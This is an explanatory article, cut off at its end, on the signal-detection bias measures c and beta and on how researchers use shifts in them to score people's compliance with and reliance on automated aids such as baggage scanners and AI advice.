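# Signal-detection response bias (c) and criterion beta as measures of how people rely on automated aids

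## What are c and β, and how are they computed?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people choose between two answers when the evidence is uncertain, as when a doctor decides whether a scan shows a tumour. It separates sensitivity, written d' ("d prime"), from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart. Response bias is how readily the person gives one of the two answers whatever the case, and its most common measures are c and β (beta). Psychologists first applied the theory to perception. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with machines, also apply it to people who have an automated aid, which is any system, such as a warning light or an AI classifier, that indicates which of two states is present. Many researchers treat a change in c or β once people have the aid as a measure of how much people use it.

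Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide whether to let each bag through or send it for a further search. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners, half of whom could switch on an aid that announced possible guns and knives or drew a red frame around them. Average d', which measures how well screeners distinguished threats from harmless bags, was practically the same without the aid (2.29) as with it (2.33). Average c was 0.43 without the aid and 0.17 with it, and a lower c means a greater readiness to answer "threat". These averages correspond to roughly 76% of weapons found and 6% of harmless bags stopped without the aid, and 84% and 9% with it. Someone who looked only at the percentage of weapons found would wrongly conclude that the aid had made screeners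 better at distinguishing threats from harmless bags.

Students with no screening experience discriminated better with the aid (d' = 1.49) than without it (d' = 1.15), and their c was lower (0.30 versus 0.63). The aided and unaided groups were different people, about 15 in each, and Chavaillaz and colleagues report comparing them only on d' in the pre-test. Part of the difference in c may therefore have existed before anyone saw the aid.

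### Two distributions and a criterion

The theory assumes that each case gives the person some amount of evidence, which varies along a single scale. For a baggage screener, the evidence might be how much the most suspicious shape in the bag looks like a weapon. Cases that contain the target are "signal" cases, and the rest are "noise" cases. The evidence varies within each kind, since an umbrella handle can look alarming and a knife seen edge-on can look harmless. When plotted, the evidence forms a bell-shaped curve for each kind of case. The signal curve is further to the right, and the two curves overlap.

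Because of the overlap no cut-off is free of errors, but the person still has to answer. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the person switches from answering "noise" to answering "signal". Four outcomes are possible:

| | Person answers "signal" | Person answers "noise" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal case | Hit | Miss |
| Noise case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal cases in which the person answers "signal", and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases in which the person answers "signal". These two rates determine the other two in the table, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

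Moving the criterion to the left raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and moving it to the right lowers both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time is to reduce the overlap of the distributions. This difference makes it possible to separate sensitivity from bias.

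The percentage of correct answers cannot separate sensitivity from response bias. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of studied and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The other answers "old" to 98% of the old faces and to half of the new ones, which makes 74% correct overall. Both have a d' of about 2 and differ only in where they put the criterion, although the second person's lower score suggests a worse memory. Stanislaw and Todorov give the practical example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can see the faults as well as before but have become more reluctant to answer "faulty". A remedy for reluctance would fail if the cause were reduced sensitivity.

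### The formulas

All the measures use the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets and statistics programs have it built in (NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R). With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

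β = exp(0.5 × [z(F)² − z(H)²])

Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the peaks of the signal and noise distributions, in standard deviations. At a d' of 0, the person cannot tell signal from noise.

c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, where the noise and signal curves cross and the evidence is equally likely in either kind of case. If the noise distribution peaks at zero, the signal distribution peaks at d' and the neutral point is halfway between them, at d'/2. The criterion is at −z(F), because a share F of the noise cases lies to its right. Subtracting d'/2 from −z(F) gives c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]. A negative c means that the criterion lies to the left of the neutral point and the person leans towards "signal", which researchers call liberal. A positive c means a lean towards "noise", which they call conservative.

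β describes the same cut-off as a ratio. At any amount of evidence one can divide the height of the signal curve by the height of the noise curve, and the result is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often that much evidence turns up in a signal case than in a noise case. β is the likelihood ratio at the criterion. A person with a β of 3 answers "signal" only when the evidence is at least three times as likely under signal as under noise. A β of 1 is neutral, values below 1 are liberal and values above 1 conservative. The scale is lopsided, with all the liberal values squeezed between 0 and 1, and for this reason many researchers analyse the natural logarithm of β, which is negative for liberal people, zero for neutral ones and positive for conservative ones.

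Suppose a screener sees 100 bags with a weapon and 100 without, and answers "threat" for 80 of the bags with a weapon and 30 of those without. Then H is 0.80 and F is 0.30, so z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.524.

- d' = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37 (rounded)
- c = −0.5 × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16
- β = exp(0.5 × [0.275 − 0.708]) = 0.81

The screener is slightly liberal. In the picture, the criterion is at 0.52 and the neutral point is at 0.68. At the criterion, the signal curve has a height of 0.280 and the noise curve a height of 0.348, and dividing the first by the second gives β again. The sign of c can be checked from the error rates alone, without calculating z. Huang and Ferreira (2020) explain in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* that c is zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate and negative when false alarms are the more common error. Here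 the screener misses 20% of the weapons and stops 30% of the harmless bags, so c must be negative.

The check is worth making because papers are inconsistent about the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus out of the formula, so that a negative value means a lean towards "noise". Wixted gives the liberal person in the memory example a c of −1 but prints the formula without the minus, which would make it +1. Chavaillaz and colleagues print the formula with the minus, but their discussion describes the aided screeners as giving fewer "threat" answers, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. By their own formula, a fall in c from 0.43 to 0.17 means more hits and more false alarms. Readers can check which way a criterion moved from the hit and false-alarm rates, where a paper reports them.

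If a person answers "signal" to every signal case, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so neither c nor β has a usable value. One common correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases of that kind. Another, the loglinear correction, adds 0.5 to every person's counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to their numbers of signal and noise cases, before computing the rates. Stanislaw and Todorov report evidence that the loglinear correction works better.

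The choice of correction matters because the corrected value depends on the number of cases. With the (n − 0.5)/n correction, a perfect score on 25 signal cases gives a z(H) of 2.05, while a perfect score on 100 gives 2.58. At the same false-alarm rate, the two values of c differ by 0.26, which is as large as the difference between the screeners with and without the aid. Experiments on aids can easily run into this problem because a good aid produces near-perfect scores, and sorting the cases by what the aid advised leaves fewer of each kind.

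The formulas also assume that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Testing this requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect. If the standard deviations differ, d' changes when a person merely moves the criterion, so it no longer measures sensitivity independently of bias.

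β was for a long time the usual measure of bias, and many authors now prefer c, chiefly because a change in d' alone alters β and leaves c as it was.

### The aid as a second detector

An automated aid, like the person, is used to distinguish signal from noise. A baggage scanner for explosives computes a quantity that tends to be higher for bombs than for laptops, and it gives an alert when that quantity exceeds a threshold. So the scanner has its own hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c. Its two outputs are "alert" for signal present and "no alert" for signal absent, and the second may be a message on the screen or silence.

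Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, simulated an explosives detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. By the formulas above its d' is 2.02 and its c is 0.33. Someone standing in front of the screen needs a different pair of numbers, though. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that an alert is right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that the absence of an alert is right. Both follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With h for the aid's hit rate, f for its false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are signal cases:

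PPV = h × p / [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − f) × (1 − p) / [(1 − f) × (1 − p) + (1 − h) × p]

Explosives were present in 4.2% of the images that Huegli and colleagues used. Out of 10,000 such images, 420 would contain a bomb, and the aid would give an alert on 315 of them. It would also give an alert on about 862 of the 9,580 images without a bomb. Although the aid would be correct on 90% of all images, only 315 of its 1,177 alerts would be right, so the PPV is 27%. Of the 8,823 images without an alert, 105 would contain a bomb, so the NPV is 98.8%.

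Bombs are much rarer at real checkpoints. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, about one in 1,200 alerts from the same aid would be correct.

Designers can move the threshold, and they usually choose a liberal one so as to miss fewer targets, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They put the hit rates of current cabin-baggage detectors at 75–90% and the false-alarm rates at 6–20%. If the low ends of these ranges belong together, and likewise the high ends, the two extremes have nearly the same d' and differ mainly in c:

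| Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate | Aid's d' | Aid's c | Base rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | 2.02 | 0.33 | 4.2% | 26.8% | 98.8% |
| 75% | 9% | 2.02 | 0.33 | 50% | 89.3% | 78.4% |
| 75% | 6% | 2.23 | 0.44 | 4.2% | 35.4% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 4.2% | 16.5% | 99.5% |

The top two rows describe the same aid at different base rates. When the base rate rises to 50%, a common choice in laboratory experiments, most of the aid's alerts are correct rather than false, but the absence of an alert is considerably weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A sensible person would therefore respond to the aid quite differently in the two settings.

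### Compliance, reliance, dependence and trust

An alert can be much more or less believable than the absence of one, so it makes sense to describe people's responses to each separately. The usual terms, compliance and reliance, come from Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher. Compliance is acting as if there is a signal because the aid gave an alert. Reliance is treating a case as safe because the aid gave no alert. PPV helps show whether compliance is wise, and NPV helps show whether reliance is. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, and the results suggested that people's trust in a warning system might have two dimensions. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) then developed the distinction between compliance and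 reliance.

The same people can show little compliance with an aid's alerts and a lot of reliance on the aid when it gives no alert. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, professional screeners looked for bombs hidden in electronic devices inside packed bags. They ignored many of the aid's correct alerts and missed most of the bombs for which it gave no alert. The researchers attributed these misses to too much reliance, although some of the bombs may simply have been hard to see.

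"Reliance" is an awkward term because in everyday English it means leaning on something in general. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) uses the broader word "dependence" for following an aid in either direction.

Compliance and reliance are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to the aid's errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust similarly describes trusting as relying on someone plus some extra factor, with vulnerability to betrayal as part of it. A screener may search every bag that sets off an alert because the rules require it, while thinking the machine is useless. Huegli and colleagues (2025) note that people's stated trust does not always correlate strongly with how far they comply.

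"Liberal" and "conservative" describe a person's answers about the event, such as whether a bag contains a bomb, and do not by themselves mean trusting or distrusting the aid. A screener who follows the aid faithfully will be liberal after an alert and conservative when there is none. A screener who suspects that the aid misses bombs may be liberal out of distrust, answering "threat" more readily when the aid gives no alert. To interpret a negative c in relation to the aid, we need to know at least what the aid recommended in those cases and how the same person answers without it.

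## Why can c and β give different answers about the same person?

c and β can give different answers mostly because β depends on d' as well as on c. For a person who does better than chance, both measures show the same direction of bias (if c is negative, β is below 1), but they can differ on how strong the bias is and whether it changed when the person got an aid. Across a group, the average c can even be liberal while the average β is conservative.

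### How d' links c and β

As before, the noise curve peaks at zero and the signal curve at d'. Let λ (lambda) be the position of the criterion. The height of a normal curve at λ is proportional to exp(−0.5 × distance²), where the distance runs from λ to the peak of that curve. β is the ratio of the two heights:

β = exp(−0.5 × (λ − d')²) / exp(−0.5 × λ²)

Taking the natural logarithm and multiplying out the squares removes the λ² terms, which leaves

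ln β = λ × d' − 0.5 × d'² = d' × (λ − d'/2)

The neutral point is at d'/2, so the part in brackets is c:

ln β = c × d'

The screener who stopped 80% of the bags with a weapon and 30% of those without had a c of −0.16 and a d' of 1.37. Their product, −0.22, equals the natural logarithm of that screener's β (0.81), apart from rounding. This equality holds only if both curves have the same standard deviation.

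A c of −0.5 always puts the criterion half a standard deviation to the left of the neutral point. The likelihood ratio changes more over that distance when the two curves are farther apart. If d' is 3, evidence at the criterion is about four and a half times as likely in a noise case as in a signal case, so β is 0.22. If d' is 1, it is only 1.65 times as likely, and β is 0.61. If d' is 0.1, the two curves almost coincide and β is 0.95.

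As d' approaches 0, β approaches 1 wherever the person puts the criterion. Someone with a d' of 0.1 and a c of −1 answers "signal" to 85% of signal cases and 83% of noise cases. This is a strong bias toward "signal", but β is 0.90, which looks almost neutral.

With few cases, a person's measured d' can fall below zero by chance, and β then indicates the opposite of the person's actual bias. A person who answers "signal" to 80% of signal cases and 85% of noise cases has a c of −0.94, which is clearly liberal, and a β of 1.20, which is nominally conservative. This can easily happen in experiments on aids, where researchers often compute separate scores for cases with and without an alert.

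### When an aid or practice changes d'

Suppose a person has a d' of 1 and a c of −0.5 without an aid, and an aid raises d' to 3. The higher d' does not determine where the person will now put the criterion. The table gives three possibilities.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid (d' = 1) | 84% | 50% | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| With the aid (d' = 3), same c | 98% | 16% | −0.50 | 0.22 |
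| With the aid (d' = 3), same β | 95% | 9% | −0.17 | 0.61 |
| With the aid (d' = 3), same false-alarm rate | 99.9% | 50% | −1.50 | 0.01 |

If c stays the same, a researcher who uses c will report that the aid did not change response bias, while one who uses β will report a large liberal shift. The second report is defensible, because the false-alarm rate was about three times the miss rate without the aid and is seven times the miss rate with it. If β stays the same, c shifts towards neutral. So "the aid changed people's bias" has no definite meaning until the researcher says which measure would have stayed constant if bias had not changed.

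In the baggage experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, c and β disagree about which group was more reluctant to answer "threat" when working unaided. The students had a higher average c than the professional screeners (0.63 against 0.43), which makes the students more reluctant. Multiplying each group's average c by its average d' (1.15 and 2.29) gives the natural log of β, so β is roughly 2.1 for the students and 2.7 for the screeners, which makes the screeners more reluctant. The students found about 48% of the weapons and stopped 11% of the harmless bags, against 76% and 6% for the screeners. The measures disagree because c reflects the students' fewer "threat" answers to an equal mix of bags, while β reflects the somewhat stronger evidence that the screeners, who were better at detecting weapons, needed before answering "threat".

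Experience can make c and β differ in the same way. In *Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners*, Vogelsang, Palmeri and Busey (2017) briefly showed a fingerprint to 14 examiners and 15 novices, then asked whether one half of a second print was the same or had changed. The examiners had a higher d'. They were also more conservative on a measure the researchers called the criterion, but the two groups did not differ significantly in ln β. The researchers concluded that the examiners were more conservative mainly because they had adjusted their criteria to their higher d'.

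Their "criterion" was λ, the distance from the peak of the noise curve, which equals c + d'/2. λ rises with d' even if c stays the same. For example, two neutral people (c = 0) with d' values of 1 and 3 have λ values of 0.5 and 1.5. The examiners' higher value may therefore mean only that they made fewer false alarms, as people with a higher d' usually do. Readers who see that an aid "raised the criterion" should check whether the number is λ or c.

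### Averaging over people

β has a second problem, which appears as soon as a researcher averages it. One person with a β of 4 and another with a β of 0.25 lean equally far in opposite directions, but their average β is 2.13, which looks conservative. The logarithms are 1.39 and −1.39, and their average is 0. For this reason researchers should average ln β and, if they want a β for the group, convert the average back at the end.

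The distortion grows as people differ more from one another. If ln β is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average β is 1.13, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is 1.65. An aid that some people follow and others ignore could widen the spread, which would raise the average β even if the group as a whole were no more biased towards answering "noise".

A memory experiment, which had nothing to do with automated aids, produced a striking case. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, showed photographs to 622 people and tested the next day whether they recognised them. After a first test the researchers misled one group into thinking that they often failed to recognise photographs they had seen, and another that they often "recognised" photographs they had not seen. A control group got no feedback. On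 the second test the averages were:

| Group | Mean c | Mean β |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they missed old photographs | −0.15 | 1.32 |
| No feedback | 0.16 | 1.70 |
| Told that they falsely recognised new ones | 0.40 | 2.32 |

Both measures put the groups in the same order, but the first group is liberal by its mean c and conservative by its mean β. The standard deviation of β in that group was 1.36, which is larger than the mean. Since β cannot fall below zero, this suggests that a minority of very high values pulled the mean up.

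The effect of the feedback was also harder to see in raw β, where differences between the groups accounted for 6% of the variance, compared with 16% in c. Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand to give c more weight if the two disagreed, because β is a ratio and more likely to violate the assumptions of the statistical tests.

Taking the logarithm of β removes the skew but not the influence of d'. Suppose one person in a group of two has a c of −0.6 and a d' of 1, and the other has a c of 0.3 and a d' of 3. Their average c is −0.15, which is liberal. Their values of ln β are −0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.15, which is conservative. The person with the higher d' counts for more in the average of ln β. A similar effect may also have contributed to the mismatch in the memory experiment, but the group means cannot show how much.

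Researchers still average raw β. In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues (2025) had 20 students listen for short alert sounds in the noise of a military truck, at four levels of loudness. The researchers averaged β across students, found that the averages were significantly above 1, and concluded that the students were conservative. The students may well have been conservative, but a group that is neutral on average will also have a mean β above 1 if its members' β values differ. Here each β rested on only about ten alerts of a given kind and loudness, so chance added a good deal of spread.

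Cummins and colleagues found no overall effect of loudness on β, while d' rose steeply as the alerts got louder. If β really stayed constant above 1, c must have moved towards neutral as the alerts became easier to hear. Loudness would then have affected bias as measured by c, but not as measured by β.

### Two alternatives: c' and B''

Some researchers divide c by d' to get the relative criterion, c', which expresses the criterion's distance from the neutral point as a share of the distance between the two peaks. *Chapter 2*, a set of unsigned notes on Macmillan and Creelman's textbook of detection theory, gives an example in which training raises people's d' from 1 to 2 while their c stays at −0.73. Their c' goes from −0.73 to −0.37, which indicates less bias, but their β goes from 0.48 to 0.23, which indicates more.

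c' is based on the idea that a departure of half a standard deviation is small when the curves are far apart and large when they nearly coincide. But c' becomes very large as d' approaches 0 and is undefined when d' is 0.

B'' ("B double prime") avoids the z function and is usually called non-parametric, meaning that its users do not have to assume normal curves. When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false-alarm rate F, the formula is

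B'' = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

It runs from −1, an extreme bias towards "signal", to 1, an extreme bias towards "noise". If H is lower than F, the sign has to be reversed. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some researchers have used this formula, which Grier published in 1971, while claiming to compute an earlier measure by Hodos.

B'' also changes with d' when c does not, as the next table shows for a person whose c is always −0.5.

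| d' | β | ln β | c' | B'' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −5.00 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −1.00 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −1.50 | −0.17 | −0.71 |

B'' can still be calculated when the hit rate is 1, which is part of its appeal. But the result is always −1, whether the false-alarm rate is 1% or 60%. With a good aid, many people will find every target, and all of them would count as extremely liberal by B''.

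### The case for c and the case for β

The measure c is independent of d' and remains informative when d' is 0, where β is always 1. Stanislaw and Todorov add that c assumes only that people compare the evidence with a cut-off, which some researchers find more plausible than that they judge a ratio of likelihoods. They list Macmillan and Creelman among those who recommend c.

*Vigilance and Signal Detection Theory* (See, Warm and colleagues, 1997) reports three experiments on vigilance, the task of watching for occasional signals over a long period. The researchers compared β, c, B'' and two other non-parametric measures as indicators of people's willingness to respond. They judged β inadequate "in every respect" and c the most effective of the five. Among the non-parametric measures, they preferred a variant called B''D to B''. Many users of alarms do a similar task, so this result deserves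 some weight in research on aids.

Researchers can compare the measures by changing only how hard the cases are and seeing which measure stays the same. According to *Chapter 2*, the results of See and colleagues fitted a constant c, as did those of a 2003 hearing experiment by Hautus and Collins. In 1998, Stretch and Wixted found that a constant β fitted better in a recognition-memory task. People apparently keep different things constant in different tasks, so a researcher cannot assume without testing that people using an aid will keep c constant.

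The argument for β is based on how a person should respond. If all errors are equally bad, a person should maximize correct answers by answering "signal" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that a case is a signal. With signals in 20% of cases, the best β is 4 for everyone, however well they can tell the cases apart. The best c is ln 4 divided by d', which is 1.39 for a person with a d' of 1 and 0.46 for a person with a d' of 3.

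Consider someone who follows this rule perfectly, first with a d' of 1 and then with a tool that sharpens the image and raises d' to 3. The hit rate goes from 19% to 85%, and the false-alarm rate barely moves, from 3.0% to 2.5%. c falls by 0.92, and a researcher who looked only at c might report that the tool had made the person much readier to answer "signal". β is 4 throughout, because the person applied the same rule to better evidence. (A tool that gives advice about each case also changes p for that case, and with it the best β.)

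c is suited to describing how a person's answers changed, as long as the researcher reports d' beside it. β is suited to judging whether the person was too cautious or too ready to answer "signal", given the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error, and researchers should analyse it as ln β. Readers can compute ln β if a paper gives c and d' for each person. Group averages allow only a rough estimate, because ln β is the product of c and d', and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

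## How is a change in the criterion turned into a score for use of the aid?

Two competent judges of the same cases will often agree without having heard from each other. Counting how often people agree with an aid, the simplest way to measure how much they use it, therefore includes agreement that the aid did not cause. Suppose there are two possible answers, a person is right on 80% of cases and an aid on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and both are wrong, and so give the same answer, on 2% (0.2 × 0.1). The person agrees with the aid on 74% of cases without seeing its output. Someone who is right on 95% of cases would agree with the same unseen aid 86% of the time.

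A high agreement rate may therefore reflect skill. To measure use, researchers have to compare people's answers with those they would have given without the aid. One way is to subtract one c from another, which gives a score for compliance and a score for reliance.

### Agreement rates and their baseline

In the baggage experiment with screeners and students, Chavaillaz and colleagues computed agreement separately for the aid's two outputs. The compliance rate was the share of alerts after which the participant answered "threat". The reliance rate was the share of images without an alert for which the participant answered "no threat". Compliance was 76% for screeners and 58% for students, and reliance was 96% and 88%. The researchers concluded that the screeners complied and relied more, and suggested that experience had taught them to judge the aid better, since their rates were close to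 its reliability of 75% when it gave an alert and 100% when it did not.

Results from the participants who worked without the aid provide an estimate of how often people would agree with it through skill alone. The aid never missed a weapon. Its errors were alerts on harmless bags and "miscues", in which it pointed to the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon. If these errors were equally common, about 80% of the alerts were for bags with a weapon. Unaided screeners found about 76% of weapons and stopped 6% of harmless bags, so they would have answered "threat" to about 62% of the images with an alert. The same calculation for the students gives 41%.

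| | Expected from unaided performance | Actual rate with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners: "threat" after an alert | 62% | 76% |
| Students: "threat" after an alert | 41% | 58% |
| Screeners: "no threat" after no alert | 94% | 96% |
| Students: "no threat" after no alert | 89% | 88% |

On these figures, the alerts raised the screeners' agreement by 14 percentage points and the students' by 17. The screeners' higher compliance rate seems to come from finding more weapons by themselves, and neither group shows much reliance. The expected rates are rough because they come from group averages and from different people, and the compliance rates leave out three screeners who never switched the aid on. The split between the two kinds of error matters less, because even if all the errors had been false alarms, the expected gap between the groups would be 17 points, close to the actual 18.

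Researchers who study advice from AI systems have the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, points out that people's agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced them. In most of the 22 experiments reviewed, people answered first, then saw the advice and decided whether to change their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where their first answer differed from the AI's. It leaves out the other cases because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, when the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or had the same opinion.

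Two more ratios, RAIR and RSR, take account of who was right. RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. RSR is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was correct and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 1. ("Reliance" in this literature means following the AI in either direction, which human factors researchers call dependence.) Neither ratio distinguishes cases where the AI gave an alert from cases where it did not. For example, a doctor's RAIR rises whether they follow correct advice to diagnose a tumour they had missed or to withdraw a wrong diagnosis of one.

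Many aids, including baggage scanners, show their output together with the case, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an alternative that uses a control group without AI. The acceptance rate for a case is the difference between the share of the control group who disagree with the AI's recommendation and the share who disagree after seeing it, divided by the control group's share. If 60% of the control group disagree and 45% of those who see the advice do, the acceptance rate is 15/60, or 25%. If disagreement is higher among those who see the advice, the rate for that case is set to zero. This hides any tendency to do the opposite of what the AI recommends, and it tends to raise the average because chance movements away from the AI count as zero.

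### The two criterion scores

Researchers in human factors use c to make the comparison with unaided answers. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, define the scores as follows:

compliance = c without the aid − c after an alert

reliance = c after no alert − c without the aid

To find c after an alert, a researcher computes the hit and false-alarm rates from only the cases in which the aid gave an alert, then does the same for the cases without one. Following the aid lowers c after an alert and raises it after no alert, so the researcher subtracts in opposite directions to get a positive number for following the aid in both cases.

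These scores have an advantage over agreement rates, which depend on the mix of signal and noise cases. Most cases with an alert are signal cases, and most cases without one are noise cases. This mix does not affect c, because the hit rate is calculated only from signal cases and the false-alarm rate only from noise cases.

A compliance score of 0 means that the person's criterion is the same after an alert as without the aid, which Wiczorek and colleagues interpret as a total lack of compliance. A score of 0.5 means that c is half a standard deviation lower after an alert than without the aid. A negative score means that the person is less willing to answer "signal" after an alert than without the aid. A negative reliance score means that the person is more willing to answer "signal" when the aid is silent than when there is no aid. This could happen if the person suspects that the aid misses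 signals, or if something has made them more willing to answer "signal" in general.

The case for an unaided baseline goes back to *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues, 2009), a study of a computer system that reminded physicians about treatment to prevent further cardiovascular disease. The paper proposed four possible responses to reminders: compliance, reliance, spillover and reactance. Reactance usually means resisting pressure by doing the opposite, which would appear as negative compliance. Spillover presumably means that reminders make physicians more active with other patients too, which would appear as negative reliance. The study found evidence of compliance but not of reliance.

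A low c after an alert is ambiguous without a baseline. Suppose two inspectors both have a c of −0.5 after alerts. If the first also has a c of −0.5 when working alone, the alerts have not changed c and compliance is 0. If the second has a c of 0.5 when working alone, compliance is 1.

The difference between c after an alert and c after no alert does not solve this, because the unaided c cancels out and leaves the sum of compliance and reliance. Someone who follows every alert but ignores the absence of one can get the same score as someone who ignores alerts but treats their absence as proof of safety. *The message matters* (2024), a set of four experiments on cancer detection, has this limitation. In it, 152 people without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated detection program marked 20 of the cancers and 90 of the normal images with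 a message such as "Cancer Present". For the other images, it showed nothing in two of the experiments and a message such as "Cancer Absent" in the other two. Participants' c was higher for images that the program had not flagged, and the difference was larger when every image carried a message.

The gap shows that people responded to the program's output, but not how much of the response was compliance and how much was reliance, because nobody searched the images without the program. The researchers call the pattern "over-reliance", partly because people missed more cancers when the program had not flagged them. But the same difference would appear if the alerts helped people find the flagged cancers and the lack of an alert did not impair their search for the others. If the groups would have had similar criteria when unaided, comparing the experiments can suggest that one message produces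 more reliance than another, but it can't show whether there was any reliance in either group.

A positive score is evidence that people used the aid, but using it may have been unwise. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. The students judged 60 products alone and then, after training with an aid, another 200 with it. The PPV and NPV were both 90% for one aid and both 70% for the other. Average compliance ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 and average reliance from 0.2 to 1.2, depending on the aid and on whether the students learned after each answer if they were right. The scores were positive even with the poorer aid, which the students would have done better to ignore because it lowered their d' from about 1.8 to 1.6.

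Sometimes the criterion scores cannot be computed. The aid in the baggage experiment never missed a weapon, so every bag containing a weapon triggered an alert. The cases without an alert therefore had no hit rate, and c could not be calculated for them. With such an aid, researchers have to judge reliance from the false-alarm rate alone or from agreement rates with a baseline.

### A worked example

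Suppose the person from the beginning of this section, who is right on 80% of cases and makes as many misses as false alarms, first judges 100 signal cases and 100 noise cases alone. The person then judges 200 similar cases with an aid that gives an alert on 90 of the signal cases and 10 of the noise cases.

| | "Signal" answers to signal cases | "Signal" answers to noise cases | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
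| Without the aid | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.00 | 1.68 |
| After an alert | 86 of 90 | 5 of 10 | −0.85 | 1.70 |
| After no alert | 4 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| With the aid, all cases | 90 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 0.03 | 2.62 |

After an alert, the hit rate is 86/90, or 0.956, and the false-alarm rate is 0.50. The z values are 1.70 and 0, so c is −0.85. After no alert, the rates are 0.40 and 0.044, with z values of −0.25 and −1.70, and c is 0.98. The scores follow by subtraction:

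- compliance = 0.00 − (−0.85) = 0.85
- reliance = 0.98 − 0.00 = 0.98

Agreement rates give a similar impression here when compared with the 74% agreement expected if the person had not seen the aid. The person agrees with the aid in 91 of the 100 cases with an alert and 92 of the 100 without one.

Subtracting values of ln β instead of c would give 1.45 for compliance and 1.42 for reliance. This reverses their order because ln β is c multiplied by d', and d' is higher after an alert than after no alert. Researchers who compare the two scores should therefore check whether a small difference holds with both measures.

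The scores also depend heavily on a few cases. An accurate aid makes few errors, so there are only ten noise cases with an alert, and a single additional false alarm among them would raise compliance from 0.85 to 0.98. (If a rate reaches 0 or 1, the score depends on the correction as well.)

The scores can also be misleading when the same cases are hard for both the person and the aid. A harmless object that the scanner flags as a gun may also look like a gun to the screener. Suppose that someone who never sees the aid's output answers "signal" to 76 of the 90 signal cases with an alert and 4 of the 10 without one, and to 4 of the 10 noise cases with an alert and 16 of the 90 without one. The totals are still 80 "signal" answers to signal cases and 20 to noise cases. Yet the formulas give a compliance of 0.38 and a reliance of 0.59, even though the aid could not have influenced the answers.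 To correct for this, researchers can have people judge the same cases without the aid, sort those answers by what the aid would have shown, and compute a separate baseline for each output.

### What happens when all the cases go into one c

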